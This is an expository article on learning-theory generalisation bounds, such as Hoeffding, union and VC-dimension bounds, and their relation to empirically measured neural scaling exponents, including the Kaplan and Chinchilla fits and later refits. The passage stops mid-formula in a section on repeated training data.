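# Learning-theory bounds, neural scaling exponents and the covering numbers of deep networks

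## Loss, generalisation gap and where the exponent one half comes from

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule fitted to a finite sample of data will work on data outside that sample. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations from the late 1960s, and Leslie Valiant introduced a computer science version, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in 1984. The typical result is a bound, meaning an upper limit on some measure of error. The bound shrinks as the number of examples grows. In the best-known case it is proportional to one over the square root of that number, so four times as much data halves it.

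Neural networks, the models behind current image recognisers and language systems, are functions with many adjustable weights, sometimes billions. Researchers who plot a network's error against the amount of training data also find smooth power laws, usually with an exponent other than one half. Whether theory and experiment disagree, and in which direction, depends on the quantity each describes.

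### Splitting the test loss

A loss function scores a single prediction. In classification the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. For a model that outputs probabilities, such as a language model predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), the usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1, the loss is 0, and if it gave a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 nats.

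The training loss is the average loss over the n training examples. The test loss is the expected loss on a new example from the same source, which people estimate using held-out data. The classical theorems assume that the examples are independent draws from a fixed source, which is at best roughly true of data such as successive words in a document.

Where the data are partly random, even a perfect predictor pays something. This floor is the irreducible loss, E, and the excess loss is the test loss minus E. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, reserves the word "error" for what remains after subtracting that offset. The test loss then splits into three parts, by an identity that needs no assumptions:

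test loss = E + (training loss − E) + (test loss − training loss)

The middle term is the training shortfall, which is the model's loss on its training data minus the loss of a perfect predictor. The last term is the generalisation gap. Suppose a language model has a training loss of 2.3 nats per token and a test loss of 2.4, on text whose irreducible loss is 2.0. The shortfall is then 0.3, the gap is 0.1 and the excess loss is 0.4.

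The shortfall can also be negative. If a random tenth of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, in both the training and test data, then E is an error rate of 10%. A large enough network can memorise the wrong labels and reach zero training error. If its test error is 15%, the shortfall is minus 10 percentage points, the gap is 15 and the excess loss is only 5. The excess loss can therefore be smaller or larger than the gap.

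A learner's function class, H, is the set of all functions it can output. For a network of fixed design, these are the functions given by every setting of the weights. Even the best member of H may fall short of a perfect predictor, and much of the theory measures the learner against that best member and ignores the remaining gap. For example, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) defines the "excess risk" of a classifier as its expected error minus the lowest error rate in the class. The excess loss is larger than the excess risk by the gap between the best member of H and a perfect predictor.

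A quantity follows a power law in n if it is proportional to n^(-β) for some fixed β. Plotted on two logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope −β. Halving it takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, which is twice as much for β = 1, four times for β = 1/2 and 1,024 times for β = 0.1. For large networks the usual fit is

test loss = E + B n^(-β),

and Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give this form for the case where the model is large enough for data to be the bottleneck. The subtraction of E matters a good deal. A loss of 2 + n^(-1/2) looks almost flat on logarithmic paper, although the part that more data can remove halves with every fourfold increase in n.

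### One function, then a million

Take a single classifier that somebody wrote down before looking at any data, and let its true error rate be p. Its error rate on n examples is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and such an average typically strays from p by sqrt(p(1−p)/n), which is at most half a percentage point for n = 10,000. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits the chance of a larger deviation. For any loss between 0 and 1,

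P(|training loss − test loss| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side contains the deviation ε as nε². To keep it constant as n grows, ε must shrink like n^(-1/2), which gives the exponent one half. Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerated probability of failure δ and solving for ε gives ε = sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, ε is 0.0136.

The argument fails for a trained function, because the learner picks it for its low loss on the training data. If a million classifiers each guess at random and independently, each has a true error rate of 50% and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of getting all 20 examples in a training set right. The chance that at least one does so is about 61%, and a learner that minimises training error will then choose a classifier with zero training error, although its true error rate is 50%. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) attributes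 the failure to the dependence between the learned function and the sample, since Hoeffding's inequality requires them to be independent. For the same reason, *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) treats the one-function formula, when applied to a classifier's score on its own training set, as a diagnostic for comparison and tests experimentally how often it fails.

The repair is to require that training and test loss be close for every function in the class at once. If no member of H has a training loss far from its test loss, it does not matter which one the learner picks or how. This property is uniform convergence. For a finite class of |H| functions the proof needs one more tool, the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each function deviates by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), so the probability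 that any of them does is at most

2|H| exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(2|H|/δ), and hence

ε = sqrt(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, training and test loss differ by no more than this ε for all |H| functions.

For a class of one million functions, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the logarithm is ln(40,000,000), or about 17.5. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the root gives 0.030. With n = 40,000 the result is 0.015. The bound grows slowly with the size of the class: at n = 10,000 it is 0.0136 for one function, 0.030 for a million and 0.040 for a trillion. Goel (2025), in *Application*, a lecture on the mathematics of machine learning, works through a spam filter that flags an email if it contains one chosen keyword out of 5,000. About 2,440 labelled emails suffice to bring every rule's training error within five percentage points of its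 true error, with 95% confidence. The roughly 12.5 million rules built on pairs of keywords need about 4,000 emails.

The bound on the gap also limits the excess risk, by an argument in the same lecture. Let f be the function with the lowest training loss and g the one with the lowest test loss. The test loss of f is at most ε above its training loss, its training loss is no higher than that of g, and the training loss of g is at most ε above its test loss. So the test loss of f is at most 2ε above that of g. In the example with a million functions and 10,000 examples, this difference is at most 0.059.

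In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) interprets ln|H| as the amount of information needed to specify one member of the class. Naming one function out of a million takes about 20 bits. A rule that can be specified in few bits is unlikely to fit many examples by luck.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

In theory a network's weights are real numbers, so its class is infinite and a bound that depends on ln|H| is infinite too. The union bound is loose even for a finite class, because it adds the failure probabilities of similar classifiers as if they failed on different samples. If two classifiers disagree on only one input in a million, their training errors will deviate from their true errors on nearly the same samples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of functions with the number of distinct labellings that the class can produce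 on a finite set of points.

A class of classifiers shatters a set of m points if it can produce all 2^m labellings of them with 0s and 1s. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane, each labelling one side 1 and the other side 0, shatter any three points that do not lie on a single line. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If the points form a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and that of hyperplanes in d dimensions is d + 1.

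Once n exceeds the VC dimension k, the number of labellings grows much more slowly than 2^n. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it is at most (en/k)^k. For lines and 10,000 points, this limit is about 7 × 10^11, out of 2^10,000 possible labellings. The natural logarithm of the limit is 27, compared with 14 for a class of a million functions, so the infinitely many lines behave like a finite class of modest size.

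To turn the count into a bound, the proof has to get round the fact that test loss depends on all possible inputs and not just on n of them. It compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, the "ghost sample", whose average loss stands in for the test loss. Only 2n points then matter. Functions that agree on all of them count as one, and a union bound over the remaining labellings completes the argument. In the form that Zhao gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every function in the class at once,

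test error ≤ training error + sqrt(C (k ln(n/k) + ln(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant. The sharpest version lacks the factor ln(n/k). Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, note that this version is optimal up to a constant among bounds that depend on the function class alone.

Constants matter when a bound is evaluated numerically. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* uses the explicit form sqrt((8/n)(k ln(2en/k) + ln(4/δ))). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.16 for lines in the plane, more than five times the figure for a million functions. For a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs it comes to 1.79, which would be an error rate above 100%. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but adds nothing to what was known before training.

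The number of parameters does not determine the VC dimension. The functions that output the sign of sin(ax) have a single parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any labelling of suitably placed points. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1989 that a class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, so no worst-case guarantee exists for classes like this one. Modern networks of the usual designs have finite VC dimensions, though typically far larger than the number of training examples.

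### When the rate improves to 1/n

The rate n^(-1/2) is not the best possible in every setting. Suppose that the class contains a perfect predictor, and that the learner outputs some function with no errors on the training set. A function whose true error rate exceeds ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1−ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, the chance that any such function survives is at most |H| exp(−εn). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

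test error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

Here the exponent contains ε rather than ε², so the rate is 1/n. For a million functions and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.0017, compared with 0.030 for the earlier bound, and quadrupling the data divides it by four. For infinite classes, the VC dimension k again replaces the logarithm. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives k/n as the best worst-case rate in this setting, up to a constant.

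A curved loss also leads to 1/n, even when the data are noisy, because the excess loss grows roughly as the square of a small error in the estimate. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p = 0.6, and the model's estimate q is the share of heads in n tosses. The estimate typically differs from p by sqrt(p(1−p)/n), which is 0.049 after 100 tosses and 0.0049 after 10,000, so the absolute error in the probability has the exponent one half. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) prove this for a fair coin in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, with an expected error of about 1/sqrt(2πn).

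Now score the same estimate by log loss. The expected loss on the next toss is −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q). It is lowest at q = p, where it equals 0.673 nats for this coin, and that is the irreducible loss. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small error in q costs an amount proportional to the square of the error:

excess log loss ≈ (q − p)²/(2p(1−p)).

The average value of (q − p)² is p(1−p)/n. The factors p(1−p) cancel, so the excess log loss is about 1/(2n) whatever the bias of the coin, or 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and 0.00005 after 10,000. The same model and data give an exponent of 1/2 or 1 depending on which quantity is measured. Hutter points out that the same holds for any loss that is quadratic near its minimum, and for virtually any model with a fixed number of parameters and more data than parameters.

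The coin example has caused some confusion in the literature. Hestness and colleagues add that their proof of the exponent one half carries over to the "absolute KL-divergence" (KL divergence is the usual name for excess log loss). That can be right only if one takes the absolute value of each outcome's term separately, because in the ordinary KL divergence the contributions of order n^(-1/2) from heads and tails cancel. In the blog post *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli*, Cho (2020) derived the gain from Δ extra tosses as Δ/n times a factor that depends on how the tosses fall, and warned that the derivation had weak steps. The factor is of order 1/n on average, so the expected gain is of order Δ/n², which agrees with the slope of the curve 1/(2n).

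The numerator grows with the number of outcomes. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, states that as n grows with the number of outcomes d fixed, 2n times the excess log loss of the observed frequencies tends to a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is d − 1, which corresponds to an excess loss of (d−1)/(2n). Raw frequencies give zero probability to any outcome missing from the sample, so the log loss is infinite if that outcome later occurs. Laplace's remedy of adding one to every count prevents this and keeps the expected excess below ln(1 + (d−1)/(n+1)) for every distribution, or roughly 1/n for a coin. More careful smoothing achieves (d−1)/(2n) plus smaller terms, which *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) cites as the best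 worst-case value. With 1,000 outcomes and 100,000 observations, (d−1)/(2n) is about 0.005 nats.

*Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, 2015) connects several more general conditions for the fast rate. One of them, the Bernstein condition, roughly requires that a function whose test loss is close to the best in the class also have nearly the same loss as the best function on individual examples. The noise in comparing the two functions then shrinks as their test losses get closer, so the learner can tell them apart with less data. Squared loss over a convex class (one that contains every average of its members) allows the rate 1/n, a result that *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) traces to work by Lee and colleagues in 1998. Weaker conditions give exponents between 1/2 and 1.

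### What a bound leaves open

Zero-one loss on noisy data has no such curvature, and a coin again shows the consequence. Suppose the learner bets on whichever side came up more often in n tosses. If the probability of heads is 0.505 and n is 10,000, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.005, so the learner bets on tails about 16% of the time. Each such bet raises its error rate by 0.01. For every n, a coin with a bias of about half of n^(-1/2) raises the learner's error rate by about 0.16 × n^(-1/2) on average. No other rule removes this increase in the worst case.

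A coin's bias does not shrink as the number of tosses grows. If the probability of heads stays at 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of betting on the wrong side after n tosses below exp(−0.02n), which is about two in a billion for 1,000 tosses. The worst-case bound is still correct for this coin, but it is far too high to be useful. Bousquet and colleagues explain that a worst-case theory traces only the upper envelope of the learning curves of all possible data sources, because the worst source may be different at each n. Each curve can fall exponentially while the envelope falls like 1/n. Hanneke and Xu worked out how much the individual and worst-case rates can differ for learners that minimise training error on noisy data.

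| Function class | Worst case over all data sources | Any one fixed data source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | n^(-1/2) | exponential, e^(-n) |
| Infinite, with finite VC dimension | n^(-1/2) | faster than n^(-1/2) |
| Infinite VC dimension | no guarantee | can be arbitrarily slow |

The constants in the right-hand column depend on the source, so the exponential decline may begin late. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.5001, the learner needs tens of millions of tosses before its bet is reliable. Because a bound is only an upper limit, an observed curve can fall faster without contradicting it. A curve that falls more slowly can also stay below the bound for a long time if it starts far below it.

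Most bounds concern the generalisation gap. Such a bound limits the test loss only when added to the measured training loss, so it does not determine how fast the test loss will fall. The distinction is clearest for language models trained in a single pass. Hutter gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which with high probability used each item of its training data at most once. The loss of such a model on each new batch, measured before the weights are updated, is a loss on unseen text. Its running training loss is therefore already an estimate of its test loss, so there is hardly any gap left to bound, and nearly all of the excess loss is training shortfall.

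The exponents 1/2 and 1 also depend on the class staying fixed as n grows, but practitioners usually enlarge their networks as they get more data. If ln|H| grew in proportion to the square root of n, the finite-class bound would fall like n^(-1/4), and if it grew in proportion to n, the bound would not fall at all. With a network of fixed size, the gap closes but the loss levels off at that of the best member of the class. Hestness and colleagues therefore fitted a power law plus a constant to translation models of fixed size. Hutter concludes that no reasonable model with finitely many parameters accounts for the exponents below 1/2 that experimenters report for large networks. He conjectures that any explanation must assume data of unbounded complexity, so that a model of any fixed size always leaves something to learn.

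## The exponents measured in neural networks

To measure a data exponent, researchers train networks on subsets of a dataset of different sizes and fit a curve to the test losses. The exponent depends a good deal on whether they grow the network along with the data and whether they include a floor in the curve.

### Subsets and best-fit networks

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time for an early and broad study of this kind. They shuffled each training set and cut it into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, over a range of two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset they searched for the network size with the lowest loss on held-out data, often tuning the batch size and learning rate as well. The points on the resulting curve may therefore come from networks of different sizes.

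| Task | Measure | β of the composite curve |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | log loss | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | log loss | 0.094 |
| German–English translation | error rate per token | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | error rate per character | 0.299 |
| Image classification | top-1 error | 0.309 |
| Image classification | log loss | 0.35 |
| Image classification | top-5 error | 0.488 |

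Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which all of its first five choices are wrong.

The exponent varied much more between tasks and measures than between network designs. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network (networks that read text one item at a time) had exponents for word prediction within 1% of each other. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, lowered the character models' loss by about 5% throughout but moved the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. With fewer than about 25 images for each of the 1,000 classes, the image classifiers did little better than guessing, and their error began to follow the power law only with larger subsets.

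Hestness and colleagues first tested translation networks of fixed size to stay close to the theory. A fit of a power law plus a constant gave an exponent of 0.36 for the network with 17 million weights and 0.30 for the one with 48 million. The composite curve for the same task gave an exponent of only 0.128.

Much of this difference probably comes from what each exponent describes. In the fixed-size fits, the constant accounts for the error that remains once the network has run out of capacity, so the exponent measures how fast the network approaches its limit. The composite fit has no constant, so its exponent describes the whole error rate, including mistakes that no amount of data would remove. For example, a sentence often has several correct translations, and no network can always predict which one the translator chose.

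The rate at which the network grows also affects the composite exponent. Suppose the best network with P weights falls short of a perfect predictor by an amount proportional to P^(-α), and P grows like n^p. That shortfall then shrinks like n^(-pα), and the composite excess loss shrinks at this rate or the rate at which each network learns, whichever is slower. In the word models, the best network size grew roughly like n^0.7. If α is about one third, as later studies found for language models, the composite exponent cannot stay above about 0.23, however fast each network learns.

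### Language models with and without a floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, moved the question to transformers, the network design that nearly all large language models now use. For the data curve, the OpenAI team trained one large transformer on subsets of a collection of web pages and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. They fitted a pure power law,

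loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / n)^0.095.

A joint fit to model size and data gave an exponent of 0.103. The fitted formula did not match the runs on the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 weight updates. It predicts a loss of 1 nat per token at 54 trillion tokens, approaching zero as the data grows further. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the true minimum was above zero, because language is partly unpredictable, but they saw no sign that their models were near it.

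Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included the floor. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

loss = E + A P^(-α) + B n^(-β).

The first term is the irreducible loss. The second is the additional loss of the best network with P weights, and the third is the additional loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69 nats, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The networks passed over the data only once, so n counts both the examples and the amount of training, and β reflects the combined effect of the two. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that this exponent is well below the 1/2 that theory allows for such training.

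The missing floor accounts for much of the difference between 0.095 and 0.28. The slope of a curve on logarithmic axes is the percentage by which the loss falls for each 1% of extra data. In a loss L = E + B n^(-β), 1% more data lowers the second term by β percent and leaves E where it was. The fall in L as a whole is smaller, in proportion to the share of the second term:

apparent exponent = β × (L − E)/L.

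When a quarter of the loss is reducible, an exponent of 0.28 for the reducible loss appears as 0.07 for the total loss. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues reaches this point at about 10 billion tokens for a very large network, where it predicts a loss of 2.27 nats, 1.69 of which are irreducible. At 100 billion tokens the reducible share is 15% and the apparent exponent is 0.04. The total loss therefore curves on a log-log plot even when the reducible loss follows an exact power law, and the slope of a straight line fitted to it depends on the range of data in the experiment.

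Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reported in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving the floor out of a fit can cut the exponent by more than half. In their model-size example, which uses the public Pythia series of language models, adding the floor nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the squared error of the fit almost tenfold.

Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.057 for computation, while the later Chinchilla data give 0.178 for the loss above the floor. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) generated artificial learning curves from the formula with a floor and analysed them as Kaplan and colleagues had analysed theirs, using only small networks, leaving out the embedding weights and fitting a power law without a floor. This roughly reproduced the lower exponent.

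Hestness and colleagues found exponents of 0.066 and 0.094 for text, also from fits without a floor. These are apparent exponents, so β for the excess loss of those models must be higher, by an amount that depends on the floor, which the study did not estimate.

### How firmly the runs fix the exponent

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), named after the language model that Hoffmann and colleagues built according to their results. They recovered the results of about 240 runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published figure. The same formula then gave β = 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, instead of 0.28, and E = 1.82.

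The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed this. The fault also made the confidence intervals too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the fitted exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

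The two sets of constants predict nearly the same total loss for models of the size in the study. For 10 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the unrounded original constants give 2.16 nats and the new ones 2.17. But the original fit attributes 0.30 nats of this loss to the limited data, and the new fit only 0.20, because its floor is higher. When runs end well above the floor, a higher E with a steeper β can fit them about as well.

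Other teams have fitted different formulas to the same recovered runs. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, used the 200 or so runs with the lowest loss, gave network width and depth separate terms, and found β = 0.30 ± 0.01. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each network size. Their exponents run from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.085 after excluding two outliers. Their squared error was about a sixth of the single formula's. Some improvement was inevitable because separate curves have many more constants to adjust, but the result suggests that β varies with network size. If so, a single β for all networks is an average over the sizes in the study.

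*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors in the published weight counts affect the estimate of β. The published counts differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the same designs. The exponent did not change significantly when Schaeffer and colleagues substituted other counts, and it stayed within its error bars when they deliberately distorted the counts by adding a constant or tilting the trend. The estimate is therefore robust to errors in the weight counts. It is sensitive to the form of the fitted curve, and different formulas give values from 0.30 to 0.41. The errors of 0.01 and 0.02 quoted above describe only the scatter of the runs around one chosen formula.

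Exponents fitted to other data also vary. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used runs on C4, a public collection of web text, and required α and β to be equal, which gave 0.353 for both. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained small two-layer transformers on educational web pages and found exponents between 0.48 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.511. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained networks of 14 to 600 million weights on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and obtained 0.435, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.47. Their floor of 1.35 nats has an interval from 1.0 to 1.6.

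These last two studies show that a measured exponent can reach one half when the fit includes a floor. They used small networks and different text, so they do not establish that β has risen since 2022.

| Fit | Runs | β | Uncertainty | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | over 400, up to 16 billion weights | 0.28 | interval too narrow | 12 times |
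| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 of the same runs | 0.37 | standard error 0.02 | 6.5 times |
| Liu | about 200 of the same runs | 0.30 | ± 0.01 | 10 times |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | the same runs, one fit per network size | 0.41 (mean) | standard deviation 0.085 | 5.4 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | runs on C4, α and β equal | 0.35 | none given | 7.2 times |
| Qin and colleagues | new runs, up to 600 million weights | 0.435 | 95% interval 0.40–0.47 | 4.9 times |
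| Barkeshli and colleagues | new runs, two-layer networks | 0.51 (mean) | standard deviation 0.022 | 3.9 times |

### What an exponent means for data needs

The last column applies the rule that halving an excess loss that follows a power law takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. The differences between the rows grow with each halving. A developer who starts with one trillion tokens needs 16 trillion to halve the excess loss twice at β = 0.5, about 42 trillion at 0.37 and about 140 trillion at 0.28. Cutting the excess loss to a tenth takes 100, about 500 and about 3,700 times as much data at the same three exponents.

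This arithmetic covers only the part of the excess loss that depends on data. Halving the whole excess loss also requires a larger network. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, it takes about 6.7 times the tokens and 7.3 times the weights. Training computation is roughly proportional to tokens times weights, so it grows about 49-fold. With the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, it grows about 88-fold.

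Apparent exponents don't work for this calculation. With an exponent of 0.095, halving the total loss would take about 1,500 times as much data. But the total loss includes the floor, and if the floor is more than half of the current loss, no amount of data is enough.

### Forecasts from fitted curves

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it first trains many small models, fits a curve to their losses, and uses it to predict the large model's loss and the best split of the computing budget between weights and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for the budget of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. Their fits predicted that a much smaller network trained on more text would reach a lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a large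 range of tasks. Liu cites a longer extrapolation by OpenAI, which accurately predicted the performance of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Forecasts made outside the companies also use fitted curves. Besiroglu and colleagues list several that relied on the original constants and may need revision. These include Epoch AI's own upper estimate of the computation needed to train models that can replace human researchers, and a widely read blog post arguing that developers might run out of text. The exponent matters greatly for the blog post's argument because it determines how much text each further improvement requires.

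Such extrapolations can fail for several reasons. First, the constants can be hard to estimate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applied a similar formula to the rate at which models pass benchmark questions. Its estimates of the constants were unstable until the fitted models came within about two orders of magnitude of the target. This limit is not universal, since the GPT-4 forecast succeeded across four orders of magnitude. But that forecast extended a single curve of performance against computation, which is easier than extrapolating a formula with five constants.

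Scaling curves can also bend. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs, the lines led to different projections. They left this curvature out of their main analysis, although it suggested that even smaller networks might be best for large budgets. Zhao describes a scaling law as a local empirical model because slopes differ between regimes. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023), written for Epoch AI, cites work by Caballero and others which found that breaks in a trend are hard to predict from smaller runs.

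Some breaks come from poor training. Hestness and colleagues saw their word models drift above the trend once the subsets reached 10% of the dataset. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. A forecast that treated the drift as the approach to the floor would have been too pessimistic.

Changing the training text can also alter the curve. The fit assumes that new tokens resemble the old ones, but developers filter their data and change the mixture. Villalobos cites work by Sorscher and others in which pruning, or choosing which examples to keep, made the loss fall exponentially with dataset size instead of as a power law, for at least some tasks.

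Finally, fresh text may run short, and repeated text lowers the loss by less. Qin and colleagues measured the difference by keeping the usual formula but replacing n with an effective number of tokens, in which each repeated or paraphrased token counts as a fraction of a fresh one. The fraction shrinks as repeats accumulate, so the effective number approaches a ceiling, which is lower for larger networks. For a network of 600 million weights with 20 fresh tokens per weight, their constants imply that endless repetition is equivalent to adding about four more datasets of fresh text. Five times the data at β = 0.435 halves the data term, so repetition alone could reduce that term by no more than about half. A forecast that counted every repeated token as fresh would predict too low a loss.

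## Whether theory predicts slower or faster improvement

Most exponents measured in neural networks are smaller than the 1/2 and 1 of the classical theorems, so networks seem to learn more slowly than theory predicts. Yet researchers complain just as often that the theory is far too pessimistic about networks. Whether theory predicts slower or faster improvement than networks show depends on whether the function class stays fixed or grows with the data, what the theorem assumes about the task, and whether one compares exponents or the number of examples needed.

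### A fixed class of functions

Networks improve more slowly than theory predicts for a class of fixed capacity. The theorems give an exponent of 1/2 for such a class or, under favourable conditions, 1. In the early 1990s, Amari and others used methods from statistical physics to derive an exponent of 2 as well. Hestness and colleagues compared their measurements with these values and concluded that character models learn "significantly more slowly than predicted by theoretical results". Villalobos likewise wrote that the predicted exponents disagree with experiments, which usually give less than 1/2. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports exponents between about 0.13 and 0.20 for small transformers trained on short stories and Wikipedia text. Including a floor in the fit narrows the difference but seldom removes it.

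Error does not always fall more slowly than the worst-case rate. Bousquet and colleagues cite experiments by Cohn and Tesauro from 1990 and 1992 in which it fell much faster. The slow curves come from large networks trained on natural data such as text, speech and photographs.

The small exponents measured for neural networks do not contradict the theorems, which bound the generalisation gap or the excess risk of a single class of networks. The measured curves usually show the test loss of a series of networks that researchers enlarged as the data grew. That loss includes both the generalisation gap and the training loss, which falls as the networks grow. A bound on the gap does not limit how slowly the training loss falls.

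Experiments would contradict the theory only if the excess risk of a fixed-size network kept falling like n^(-0.3) when the network was trained to the lowest possible training error on far more examples than its VC dimension. The fixed-size networks in these experiments level off instead. In the speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million weights stopped at about 860 hours.

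*Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) shows that, on data without noise, a learner that minimizes training error over a fixed class can have only four rates: e^(-n), 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. A noise-free curve that kept a slope of 0.3 forever could come only from a class in the last group, for which no rate is guaranteed. Networks of one fixed size are not in that group because their VC dimension is finite. The collection of networks of all sizes has an infinite VC dimension, so a small exponent there does not contradict any guarantee.

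The fixed-size translation networks come closest to a real conflict with the theory, because their exponents were 0.36 and 0.30 even after Hestness and colleagues allowed for a floor. But the rate 1/2 describes what happens once the data far exceed the capacity of the class. The full training set held 4.5 million sentence pairs, or about 130 million tokens, and the networks had 17 and 48 million weights, which is roughly three to eight tokens per weight.

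Before that point a curve can look much flatter. Take an excess loss of k/(n + k), where k is the capacity of the class. It falls like 1/n for large n, but its slope on logarithmic axes has magnitude n/(n + k). This is 0.09 when n is a tenth of k, 0.5 when n equals k, and 0.91 when n is ten times k. Hestness and colleagues name two further possible causes. They could not control the data distribution, and they could not ensure that the class contained a function that fits the task.

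Small samples alone do not explain the curves for growing networks. A curve like k/(n + k) steepens visibly over two or three orders of magnitude, whereas the composite curves stayed nearly straight over that range, so the growth of the networks must be part of the explanation. This also weakens the hope of Hestness and colleagues that language models could improve immensely if someone raised their exponent to 1/2. That value applies to a class whose capacity stays fixed, and a class small enough to reach it quickly may contain no good model of language.

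### Language models trained in a single pass

As with GPT-3, a language model that sees each token once has almost no gap between training and test loss. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) found no overfitting in one-pass training, and a loss that followed a power law in the number of updates. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on 22 billion tokens of web text except in their largest models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap in training with few passes as extremely small compared with the irreducible loss and the training shortfall.

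The learning curve is then, in effect, a curve of training loss. Even a proof that the gap was exactly zero at every n would not determine the exponent. A theory of the exponent has to explain why the training loss falls at the rate it does.

The closest theory is about optimisation. Hutter notes that with a fixed batch size and a single pass, the number of examples is proportional to the number of updates, so the curves of error against data and against updates have the same shape. For convex functions, which have no separate valleys where an algorithm can get stuck, the error of most standard algorithms falls like one over the number of updates or one over its square root. The exponents 1 and 1/2 therefore appear again, and the measured ones are again smaller. This again does not contradict the theory, because a network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, and Hutter warns that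 the convex case may mislead.

Repeating the data reopens the gap. In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025), models with billions of weights passed over a collection of web text several times. At the start of the fifth pass the training loss dropped sharply and the loss on held-out text rose. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of repetition by comparing each run with an equally long run on fresh text. The extra test loss was about

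0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte,

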